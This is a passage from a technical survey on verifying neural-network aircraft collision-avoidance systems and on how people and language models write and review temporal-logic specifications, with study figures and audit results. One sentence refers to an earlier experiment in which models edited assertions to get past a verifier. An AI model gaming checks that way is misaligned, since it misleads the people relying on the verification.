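In that time, a strong turn moves the drone about 12 feet to the side. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advisory can prevent the near-collision. If they won't reach the same altitude for five or more seconds, they will have passed each other by then, and no advisory is needed. The risk that these two aircraft collide is therefore almost the same whether or not property 3 is true.

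In property 4, the drone is catching up with a slower aircraft, so it has several seconds in which a turn could help. But the property doesn't specify which way to turn, and it applies to only one output at a time. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy the property, yet the drone would fly almost straight into the aircraft ahead.

Katz and colleagues did not claim that their properties prevent collisions, and they left showing that following the advisories prevents them to future work. Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, call the properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

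The ten properties partially describe the controller $C$ in $W, C \vdash R$, but nobody had proved that these properties, together with the motion of the aircraft, rule out a near-collision. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, set out how such a proof should go. Each component gets a contract, which states what the component guarantees under which assumptions. The engineer proves separately that each component satisfies its contract, then proves that the contracts together imply the requirement for the whole system.

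For one of the ACAS Xu networks, Păsăreanu and colleagues found contracts automatically by grouping nearby inputs that have the same correct advisory. They proved that in 125 regions the network always gives that advisory, and that in each of another 52 it never gives one particular wrong advisory. They illustrated the final step, deriving the requirement from the contracts, with a car that brakes for traffic lights, not with an aircraft.

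### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed-loop requirement itself, which is that the drone and the intruder never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while they have no vertical separation. An encounter begins with the intruder more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) away. The drone flies at any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200.

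The assumptions favour the controller:

- the sensors are perfect;
- the drone follows every advisory exactly and at once;
- both aircraft keep a constant speed;
- the intruder flies in a straight line.

These assumptions would weaken a proof, since real intruders turn and real sensors are noisy. They do not weaken a counterexample in the same way, because a system that fails with perfect information about an aircraft that isn't manoeuvring has failed at the easy version of its task.

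Bak and Tran start from the near-collisions and work back in time:

1. They divide all near-collision states into small sets. With four squares for position, 11 bands for the drone's speed, 12 for the intruder's, 240 for heading, five previous advisories and two cases for altitude (the aircraft fly level, or one is climbing or descending towards the other), there are 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, they compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. With a constant rate of turn, the motion over a second is a linear map that can be reversed, so the result is exact.
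3. They ask whether a network would have given the advisory in question there. To keep the number of inputs finite, they round positions, speeds and headings before the network reads them. Then they simply run the network on each rounded input, and drop the states where it gives a different advisory.
4. They repeat this from the states that remain. If none remain, that near-collision cannot happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a near-collision.

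The path comes from a system with rounded inputs, so Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks. If the original networks avoid the near-collision, Bak and Tran make the rounding finer and restart the search.

Unlike Reluplex, the method does not analyse the inside of a network. It works for networks of any size, provided they have few inputs.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the original networks failed on it too. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone doesn't get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

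In a more worrying case, the drone flies at 114 feet per second and an intruder comes up from behind at 1,100. The starting positions that Bak and Tran list imply that if neither aircraft turned, the intruder would cross behind the drone and overtake it on the right at a distance of about 4,250 feet. Instead, the system's advisories turn the drone right by almost 90 degrees over 54 seconds, into the intruder's path, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other. The danger comes from following the advisories one after another, even though any single one may not look absurd.

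In a third case, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The two numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

Random simulation would have had trouble finding these cases. Developers had tested earlier versions of the logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size for each of the two altitude cases. In level flight, a batch contained 17.07 near-collisions on average, or one in about 88,000 runs. When the aircraft were also approaching each other vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. Almost all the near-collisions in level flight involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. In those 150 million level-flight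 runs, the fastest drone in a near-collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case with the drone flying at 882.

These figures are not accident rates, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, and most aircraft placed at random would miss each other anyway. The networks also come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the result does not show that any system in service has this fault. The search covered only the networks, so it does not show whether the compression introduced the collisions or the original table would also have produced some of them.

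One can also question whether "never" is the right requirement. The designers of the table weighed the risk of collision against the drawbacks of alerts, and evaluated the result by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system. By that measure, a system that prevents a thousand collisions and causes one is a success. Bak and Tran regard the tail chase as an example of the measure's danger, because the system causes a collision that would not otherwise have occurred. The average can improve while particular aircraft are worse off. Neither requirement is a logical mistake, and regulators and operators have to decide which one matches the intent.

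### Narrowing the range until a proof succeeds

After the full proof failed, Bak and Tran tried smaller ranges of speed. With the drone at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the proof succeeded for the system with rounded inputs, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and finer rounding led to a counterexample in the original networks at 964.1 feet per second. The counterexample is marginal, since the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they lose vertical separation and the limit is 500.

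The successful proof has a further gap because it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, they close 2,400 feet between checks. That is more than twice the width of the danger zone, so one could pass through the zone undetected. Bak and Tran say that known methods could close this gap by enlarging the sets.

Other closed-loop analyses had also relied on a narrow range. Julian and Kochenderfer built HorizontalCAS, a simplified system in the style of ACAS Xu, and divided its possible situations into 74.1 million cells. For each cell they computed which advisories the networks could give and which cells the aircraft could reach next. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, worked forward in a similar way on five of the original 45 networks, but covered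 every instant instead of one per second. They verified the whole system because developers usually have only a set of examples of a network's expected behaviour, and can't write a complete specification for the network alone from those examples.

| Analysis | Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 200 | 185 | proof |
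| Clavière and colleagues, intruder first seen at 8,000 feet | 700 | 600 | proof for 90.3% of starting states, the rest undecided |
| Bak and Tran, rounded inputs | 200 | 185 | proof |
| Bak and Tran, rounded inputs | 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | proof |
| Bak and Tran, original networks | 950–1,000 | 0–1,200 | near-collision |
| Bak and Tran, original networks | 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | near-collision |

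The restrictions on speed in this table are assumptions, like the braking rate on the wet road, so the proofs alone do not show that the networks are safe. The largest range with a proof starts at 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 kilometres per hour), which is faster than an airliner cruises, so it excludes nearly every drone.

The proof for HorizontalCAS was also fragile in other ways. The system's underlying table allows for an intruder that turns by up to one degree per second, but the proof needed an intruder that flies straight. When Julian and Kochenderfer slightly loosened the limits on turning, near-collisions became reachable. After they lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks, the networks alerted more often and the proof held with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second for both aircraft. They could not prove safety when the aircraft had equal speeds or when the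 measured position had errors of 5 per cent. The aircraft would not necessarily collide in these cases, because the cells overestimate where the aircraft can go. But with the position errors, many cells allowed both strong left and strong right, so the networks might have kept reversing their advice, much like the alternating network that satisfies property 4.

A narrow range is more useful if the system can detect when it is outside that range. Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that hands control to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state for which there is no proof. At their fixed speeds, the monitor would do this for about a tenth of the starting states, mostly those in which the intruder approaches from the front left or front right.

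### Deriving the property from the requirement

The properties in *Reluplex* describe advice that looks reasonable. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked in the opposite direction, on the vertical advisories of ACAS X. They began with the requirement that the aircraft not collide, and calculated in which situations an advisory is safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reworks one of their models, gives the theorem in this form:

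$$(\textit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow [((\textit{advisory};\,?L \,\cup\, \textit{skip});\,\textit{acc};\,\textit{motion})^*]\,\textit{nocol}$$

The formula $L$ means that the aircraft will stay far enough apart if the pilot follows the current advisory, even without any further advisory. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies $L$ or leaves the old one in place (*skip*). Then the pilot accelerates up or down and the aircraft move. If $L$ holds at the start, no run, however long, contains a collision.

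The question mark stands for a test, like the one on the obstacle's position that concealed a crash in the faulty car controller of Selvaraj and colleagues. Here the test applies to the advisory, so the logic discards runs in which the system gives unsafe advice. The theorem therefore covers the real ACAS X only if its advisories satisfy $L$. Jeannin and colleagues checked this and found cases where the version they examined gave advice that conflicted with the theorem.

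The model's assumptions include how quickly the pilot reacts. The model also treats each advisory as final, although a real system may revise its advice. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to subsequent advisories. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) continued the work with hybrid games, in which different players control different parts of the motion.

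$L$ is an open-loop property because it constrains a single advisory in a single situation. Unlike the ten properties, it has been proved sufficient. Katz and colleagues had already proposed combining their verifier with this work. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes this approach for neural networks that give vertical advisories. It takes a set of safe actions from a proof about the aircraft's motion and checks that the network chooses only actions from this set. The motion does not have to be analyzed again together with the network, and the guarantee has no time limit.

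The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the pilot. Julian and Kochenderfer tested such assumptions on VerticalCAS, a simplified system they also built, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They proved it safe against an intruder in level flight. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but it failed when the pilot could be up to three seconds late in following an advisory. A pilot told to descend might still be climbing on an earlier instruction and pass above the intruder. The networks could then reverse their advice and tell the pilot to climb, again too late. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that forbids a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded despite the delay.

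## Experiments with people and language models who handle specifications

When the aircraft networks violated a property, Katz and colleagues had to judge whether the networks or the property was at fault. Validating a specification involves many such judgements, but few researchers have measured how often people get them right. In most existing experiments, people write a formula for a requirement given in plain language, explain what a formula means, or decide whether a specification is good enough to rely on. In more recent experiments, language models write the formulas.

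### Putting a requirement into logic

Two researchers at Brown University once heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL to an audience that already knew something about it. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) investigates how common such mistakes are.

In the first round, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for one another, and these questions exposed misunderstandings that an expert might not have thought of. The researchers then gave the most revealing questions to 57 students in 2021, to 29 researchers who had used LTL, and to 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. Most of the questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

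When they had to put a formula into English, the students got 23 per cent of the answers wrong in 2021 and 24 per cent in 2022, and the researchers got 15 per cent wrong. Going from English to a formula was harder. Both groups of students got 47 per cent wrong, and the researchers 28 per cent. The most frequent mistakes in this direction were as follows (one answer can contain several):

| Mistake | Students 2021 (285 answers) | Researchers (58 answers) | Students 2022 (55 answers) |
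|---|---|---|---|
| "always" missing or wrongly added | 47 | 7 | 10 |
| formula too weak in some other way | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| temporal operator misused | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| correct for another reasonable reading of the English | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| right condition at the wrong moment | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| "eventually" missing or wrongly added | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| wrong signal or logical connective | 9 | 2 | 6 |

A missing "always" can remove nearly all of a requirement. Without its $\mathbf{G}$, the rule about stopping for obstacles becomes

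$$\textit{obstacle ahead} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,8]}\,(v = 0)$$

which concerns only the first moment of the drive. If the road is clear when the car sets off, the formula is true whatever the car does later.

One of the sentences to translate said that the red light is on for a single step, which may be any step. A common wrong answer was

$$\mathbf{F}\,(\textit{red} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{red})$$

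where $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". In words: at some moment the light is on, and from the next step it stays off. People who write this seem to think of the first moment at which the light is on, but the formula is also true of a light that comes on five times, because it can refer to the fifth. Fifteen students and two specialists in formal methods made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. If *red* stood for a dose of insulin, the formula would allow any finite number of doses from one upwards. A correct version is

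$$\neg\textit{red}\ \mathbf{U}\ (\textit{red} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{red})$$

The test for inherent vacuity, which looks only at the formula, passes both of these faulty formulas, because every part of them still matters.

Greenman and colleagues also list $\mathbf{G}\,\textit{red}\ \mathbf{U}\ \neg\textit{red}$ as a common wrong answer and call it unsatisfiable. The answer is wrong, but a light that is off at the start satisfies it, because the left side of "until" need not hold if the right side is already true. Their mistake is harmless, though it suggests that specialists looking for errors in LTL can still make them.

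Some mistakes came from the notation. In 2021 the students used Electrum, which wrote $\mathbf{X}$ as "after". Some students used the word in its ordinary English sense and wrote "Red after (not Red)". Electrum treated the space before "after" as "and", so it accepted the formula with a different meaning and gave no warning. The board that oversees Alloy, the language Electrum extends, has agreed to stop treating a space as "and", so this mistake will now produce an error message. The 2022 course also renamed the operator "next_state", which seems to have helped, although the only evidence is a comparison between the two years' students.

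The error rates are for short formulas about lights, which participants wrote without a tool to test them. A solver that displays example runs would probably have exposed some mistakes. It would not expose all of them, because a system and its formula can be wrong in the same way, which leaves no counterexample. The students all came from one course with one instructor, and each researcher translated only two sentences into logic, so the figure of 28 per cent is rough. The figure may also leave out some misunderstandings, because a person can misunderstand an operator and still write a correct formula.

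### What a debugging tool catches

A program can find some of these mistakes without knowing what the writer intended. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, built such a program for STL and for metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which has time windows like STL but describes signals that are either true or false. They ran it on formulas from an earlier study of ViSpec, a program that turns a diagram into a formula. In that study, twenty people from a university with little or no experience of requirements and ten people from industry with some experience used ViSpec to formalise ten sentences about a car's speed and engine speed.

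| Stage | Fault | Formulas checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | formula is true of every run or of none | 87 | 5 |
| Redundancy | one of the conditions joined by "and" follows from the others | 82 | 9 |
| Vacuity | some part could be replaced by "false" without effect | 73 | 5 |

The tool therefore flagged 19 of the 87 formulas, or 22 per cent. One of the sentences asked for the speed to go over 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and to stay there for 20 seconds. Somebody wrote

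$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\bigl(v > 100 \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}\,(v > 100)\bigr)$$

Every possible run satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment, which is enough to satisfy the formula. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at the start. The user had written an arrow where "and" would have worked. A person with a background in formal logic gave the same answer in a separate online survey, so the diagrams did not cause the mistake.

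Such a warning tells the user that something is wrong, but the user still has to work out what. Another sentence asked that, at every point in the first 40 seconds, the speed go over 100 within the next 10. One answer was

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,40]}\,(v > 100) \wedge \mathbf{G}_{[0,40]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,(v > 100)$$

The tool correctly reported that the right-hand half is redundant, since a car that is always above 100 also goes above 100 within any 10 seconds. But the right-hand half is the correct translation of the sentence. A user who deletes it because of the warning keeps the incorrect half, which requires the car to stay above 100 for the full 40 seconds.

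The other 68 formulas passed all three stages, but they may still be wrong. Dokhanchi and colleagues say their method finds only some of the logical problems. If the sentence gives 100 and the user enters 110, no stage will detect the error.

They also built a check for use during testing, which reports runs in which the left side of an arrow never becomes true. They tried it on a simulated automatic transmission with four requirements. In English, one of them asks that the car's speed $v$ exceed 80 within ten seconds and that the engine speed $\omega$ stay below 4500 from then on. Their formula for it is

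$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\bigl(v \ge 80 \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(\omega \le 4500)\bigr)$$

This formula has an arrow where the English sentence has "and", just like the formula that is always true. A car that is below 80 at any moment in the first ten seconds satisfies it, whatever its engine does. In 1,996 of the 2,000 simulated runs, the car didn't reach 80 in the first ten seconds, so those runs satisfy the formula but violate the English sentence. The tool reported all 1,996 as vacuous, which gave its user a strong hint that something was wrong. Dokhanchi and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the tests need more interesting inputs. That is the usual explanation, but here the formula is also wrong.

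### Deciding whether a specification is good enough

A person who approves a specification has a different task from the one who writes it. The reviewer has to consider every behaviour the specification allows and ask whether any of them would be unacceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home without running into a red player, and the red players never move. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification for blue's plans, and chose one of three answers:

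- every plan that meets the specification wins the game;
- no plan can meet the specification;
- some plans that meet the specification lose the game.

A simplified specification of this kind (not one from the experiment) might be

$$\mathbf{F}\,\textit{at flag} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\textit{at home} \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{touching red}$$

The right answer is that some plans that satisfy the specification lose. The specification includes everything that matters, and the obvious plan that satisfies it wins. But a player who starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there also satisfies it, because it doesn't require the player to visit home after reaching the flag.

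Sixty-two adults took part. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also wrote to formal methods groups they had no connection with. Participants read the rules and an explanation of the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. They received $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the best score.

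On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33 per cent, but half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "every plan wins" would have scored about 50 per cent.

Many participants leaned towards judging specifications valid. They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. In a safety review, wrongly accepting a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the reviewer approves a specification that needs changing.

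Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected about single runs and found signs of the same bias. Accuracy was higher in the Greenman study, but in one of its three rounds, correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones for runs that violated the formula. Its participants all had some training and only had to choose between two answers about one run.

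Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were highly confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers.

Scores rose only weakly with familiarity. The rank correlation was 0.279, which corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variation in rank. Thirteen people are too few to show how well experts do in general, and they rated their own familiarity, although the researchers lowered some ratings after reading participants' descriptions of their experience. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists mostly use formulas in other ways and may have had no practice checking them by hand. They also cite experiments by Vinter and colleagues with the specification language Z, in which years of experience predicted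 accuracy better than type of training.

The format of a specification, whether raw formula, indented English text or decision tree, had no measurable effect on how accurately participants answered, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Participants preferred the English, and several wrote that it was closer to natural language. Length and nesting had no significant effect on accuracy either, but the specifications were all short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and participants tended to make slightly more mistakes on the more complex ones.

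The experiment used a grid with motionless opponents, which is very different from an aircraft. The participants were new to the task and had no tools, and a wrong answer cost them 67 cents. Half of the specifications were valid, whereas a reviewer at work may see a very different proportion and know roughly what it is. If 90 per cent are valid, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90 per cent of the time but never finds a fault. The 45 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to industry, but the bias towards approval might, since it also appeared in Vinter's experiments with people trained in Z.

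Siu and colleagues wanted to test the claim, common in their field, that formal specifications are useful because people can understand them. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability and found 25 that made such a claim. Three of these cited research from the social sciences in support. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

### Attempts to help the reviewer

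In *STL* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, again including Siu, tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, a standard teaching method in which learners work with the material themselves. One group validated STL specifications without active learning, a second with it, and a third with it and with feedback on their work. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The three groups did not differ significantly, so the higher average than in the earlier experiment is not evidence that the teaching worked. The teaching may still have had an effect, but not an obvious one, and about a third of the judgements were still wrong.

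People do better when the task is smaller. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, an interface for asking questions about how a trained program behaves. In one experiment, the program drove a car among other cars. Users build a query in a restricted form, and the system translates it into LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. People without training in logic matched descriptions of behaviour to the right query out of four, and queries to the right description, well enough for the researchers to call the results "highly encouraging". The two main mistakes were confusing "behind" with "in front of" and misunderstanding the constraints on what happens during a run, which those participants mostly ignored.

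This result is compatible with the poor scores at capture the flag. Someone picking the best of four descriptions needs only a rough understanding of the query and knows that one of the four is right. A reviewer has to find a plan that obeys every rule and still loses, and may not know whether one exists. Overlooking a constraint can also lead the reviewer to the wrong verdict.

### Language models as translators

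Engineers can also have a language model translate a sentence into a formula. The model then has no verifier to satisfy, unlike in the experiment where models edited assertions to get past one, but its translation can still be wrong. Translations are usually measured on syntactic correctness (whether the formula is well-formed) and semantic correctness (whether it has the right meaning). For LTL, semantic correctness can be tested exactly. Somebody writes a reference formula for each sentence, and a program checks whether the reference and the model's formula are true of exactly the same runs. This test accepts $\neg\mathbf{F}\,\neg x$ when the reference is $\mathbf{G}\,x$.

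*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) each describe a system of this kind and report both measures, on different sets of sentences:

| System | Well-formed | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 67.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 71.3% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
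| Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B with LTLGuard, best settings | 92.8% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B alone | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B with LTLGuard, best settings | 92.8% | 67.1% |

The top five rows of the table use the sentences in *NeuroNL2LTL* and the rest use those in *LTLGuard*, so there is little value in comparing scores between the two groups. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model, reached 78.6 per cent equivalence on the *LTLGuard* sentences with the additional software and 68.5 per cent without it. The sentences evidently affect the score as much as the model does. The large commercial models in the table date from 2024, so their scores are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

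In every row, more formulas are well-formed than correct. Both systems force the output to follow the grammar of LTL, which nearly eliminates malformed formulas but doesn't ensure that a formula means the same as the sentence. Examples help the models get the meaning right. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about six percentage points from five worked examples, and the semantic gains in *LTLGuard* tended to be largest when the software also looked up examples relevant to the sentence.

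The results in *NeuroNL2LTL* also show how much the automatic checks miss. The system tests whether a formula is well-formed, whether any run can satisfy it, and whether it is more than trivially true, much like the first stage of the debugging tool by Dokhanchi and colleagues. Of its outputs, 86.2 per cent pass. Since at most 27.8 per cent are equivalent to the reference, at least 58.4 per cent pass every check but differ from the reference in meaning, which is more than two thirds of the formulas that pass.

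In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of software agents that use language models to plan their actions, and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8 and 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, were semantically correct. The reviewers give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each depends on one or two studies in a narrow area, and they expect further studies to produce substantially different figures.

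### Who decides that a translation is correct

All these percentages depend on reference formulas that people wrote. If 28 per cent of the formulas that experienced researchers wrote for Greenman and colleagues were wrong, some of the references may be wrong too, unless somebody checked them with unusual care. When a reference is wrong, a model loses a point for a correct answer or gains one for repeating the mistake.

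Even a correct reference represents only one reading of the sentence. Greenman and colleagues asked students to formalise sentences in which a light "will turn on", meaning that the light is on now or later. Some students required the light to be off first and then come on, which is a reasonable and arguably more literal reading. Such answers account for 18 of roughly 134 incorrect ones in 2021. The number fell to one among the researchers, after Greenman and colleagues had reworded the questions. An automatic comparison would mark every such answer wrong, although the error comes from the ambiguous English.

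Formal comparison becomes impractical for richer logics. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with requirements about what a group of agents can achieve together, for example that two robots can ensure a delivery whatever a third one does. A faithful translation may use different names for the robots and events than the reference does, which leaves no common model in which a program could compare the two. The researchers therefore count exact matches as correct and have a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, decide whether the remaining translations have the same meaning as the reference. They chose this model because it agreed best with human judges, and they did not let it grade its own translations. This is sensible, but it still relies on people's ability to compare formulas.

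Another way to avoid comparing formulas is to test them on examples. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for specifications of ordinary programs. A specification should accept the output of a correct program and reject the output of one that the researchers deliberately broke. For every correct example, a language model must formally prove that the specification accepts it, and a proof checker checks the proof. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best model tested, and 28 per cent of its specifications passed every stage.

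That figure means something different from the similarly low ones for temporal logic, because a correct specification can fail the test. Yang and colleagues also ran the test for correct examples on 164 specifications that experts had written and reviewed. Even with the most successful model as the prover, only 30.5 per cent passed. Most of the failures therefore came from the difficulty of finding proofs, and many of the models' specifications that failed may also be correct. For this reason, Yang and colleagues count a failed proof as inconclusive. The test can also pass incorrect specifications, because it uses only ten wrong outputs per program and requires no proof when the model judges that a specification rejects one of them.

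Someone who types a new instruction to a robot can't use any of these tests, because the instruction has no reference formula. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, which translates an instruction into LTL, works out which objects in the scene the words refer to, and synthesises a plan from both. The plan is correct relative to the formula, the chosen objects, and the model of what the robot's actions do. Somebody has to inspect the formula and the objects to find out whether they match what the user wanted. A map that marks the chosen objects may be easy enough to check, but checking the formula puts the user in the same position as the capture-the-flag participants.

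### Showing behaviour instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues suggest three ways to help reviewers. The first is to show several specifications and ask which is valid, so that a reviewer can't simply say yes. The second is to reorganise or translate a specification into an equivalent form that is easier to use, although the English text and decision trees in their own experiment did not raise accuracy. The third is to show a specification together with examples of what it allows.

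Examples are easy to get from simulation. *SPECOLA* (2026) presents a tool that evaluates STL formulas on simulated robots. Researchers usually report the share of runs in which the robot succeeds, and the tool's developers used it to question whether this success rate is a valid measure. Formulas can cover behavior that the success criterion leaves out, such as how far the gripper opens or whether the robot freezes for a while. A person can then use the robustness score to find unusual runs to watch. The tool reads exact values from the simulator at regular intervals, whereas a physical robot's sensors deliver measurements at different times and with different delays.

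Users might not need to see a formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), "active learning" means that a program selects the questions the user answers. The program starts with a large set of candidate formulas and shows the user a run, which the user judges acceptable or unacceptable. It then discards every candidate that is inconsistent with the answer. The user can also answer questions in ordinary language.

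The two formulas for "exactly once" illustrate why this could work. They are hard to tell apart on paper, but only the faulty one allows a run in which an insulin pump delivers a dose at one o'clock and another at three. Anybody who wants a single dose will immediately reject that run, which eliminates the faulty formula. If each answer eliminates half of the candidates, 20 answers are enough to narrow a million formulas to one.

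The method works only if the intended formula is among the candidates. If the scheme discards every formula that disagrees with an answer, one careless answer can permanently remove the intended one. The user's answers also depend on how the car's behaviour is displayed. A drawing of the car at its full length shows clearly that the front bumper is inside the obstacle, while a graph of $p$, the position of the car's centre, makes the car appear to have stopped in time.

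## What audits of industrial specifications found

The participants in most of those experiments had little practice and little at stake. Engineers in industry write specifications for real products, and some have published what a team found when it reviewed a whole set of specifications.

The best-known figure comes from chip design. In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM in Haifa wrote that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, meaning that part of the requirement plays no role. They added that such passes "always point to a real problem", as Ball and Kupferman quote them, either in the design or in its specification or environment. The figure reflects one group's experience with first drafts of hardware rather than a published dataset that others could check.

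### Vacuous passes in 88 models

In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), Purandare and Somenzi gave figures that can be recounted. They checked 588 formulas on 88 models, which ranged from a floating-point multiplier to noughts and crosses. Of these formulas, 470 passed, and 100 of those (21 per cent) passed vacuously.

The agreement with IBM's figure is partly a coincidence, because Purandare and Somenzi used a finer check. They replaced each of the smallest parts of a formula in turn, while IBM's method replaces only one part and works only for a restricted class of formulas. They also ran IBM's method on the 411 formulas in that class, and it flagged 34 (8 per cent).

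The finer check was worth running on the multiplier. One formula required a valid result whenever an operation started with two valid inputs. Purandare and Somenzi tried 24 replacements in it, and 20 made no difference to the verdict. By following these up, they discovered three things:

- the model's environment never set the multiplier's start signal;
- an overflow inside the multiplier could corrupt the top bit of the exponent;
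- the result was valid whatever the inputs, so the requirement could have been stronger.

A single formula revealed a fault in the environment model, a fault in the design and a weakness in the requirement. IBM's method reported no problem with this multiplier.

But the finer check also raises false alarms. In a model of the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about neighbours who share chopsticks, it flagged a formula only because it could have been written more briefly. Purandare and Somenzi call this noise and consider it a reasonable tradeoff. So IBM's "always" doesn't hold for finer checks.

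### Ten problems from Lockheed Martin

*The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed public audit of controller specifications. It covers ten problems that Lockheed Martin released to challenge verification tools. Each problem consists of requirements in English and a model in Simulink, a graphical language that many engineers use to design and simulate controllers. A team that included a control engineer went through all 74 requirements.

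The researchers formalised 69 of the 74 requirements. Two of the other five remained unclear even with the control engineer's help. One was trivial, one concerned something outside the model, and one needed a kind of time condition that their language lacked. The model checker Kind 2 could process 64 of the 69. It proved 23, found counterexamples to another 23, and left 18 undecided.

These results don't show that a third of the requirements were faulty. Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues worked on a version of the same benchmark and explain in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (2019) that the company had planted faults in the models, based on errors it had seen in the past. Some counterexamples were also artefacts. Kind 2 can't handle trigonometry, so Mavridou and colleagues let the cosine be any number between −1 and 1, and one counterexample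 relied on the cosine of 0 being 0.

Mavridou and colleagues describe two counterexamples in detail. The first exposed a fault in the requirements for an autopilot that steers away from hazards. Under one requirement, the autopilot must go from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. Under another, it must go from the transition state to normal operation when the system is supported and the sensor data are good. Both conditions can hold at once, and the autopilot would then have to enter two states. They added "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement, and the proof succeeded.

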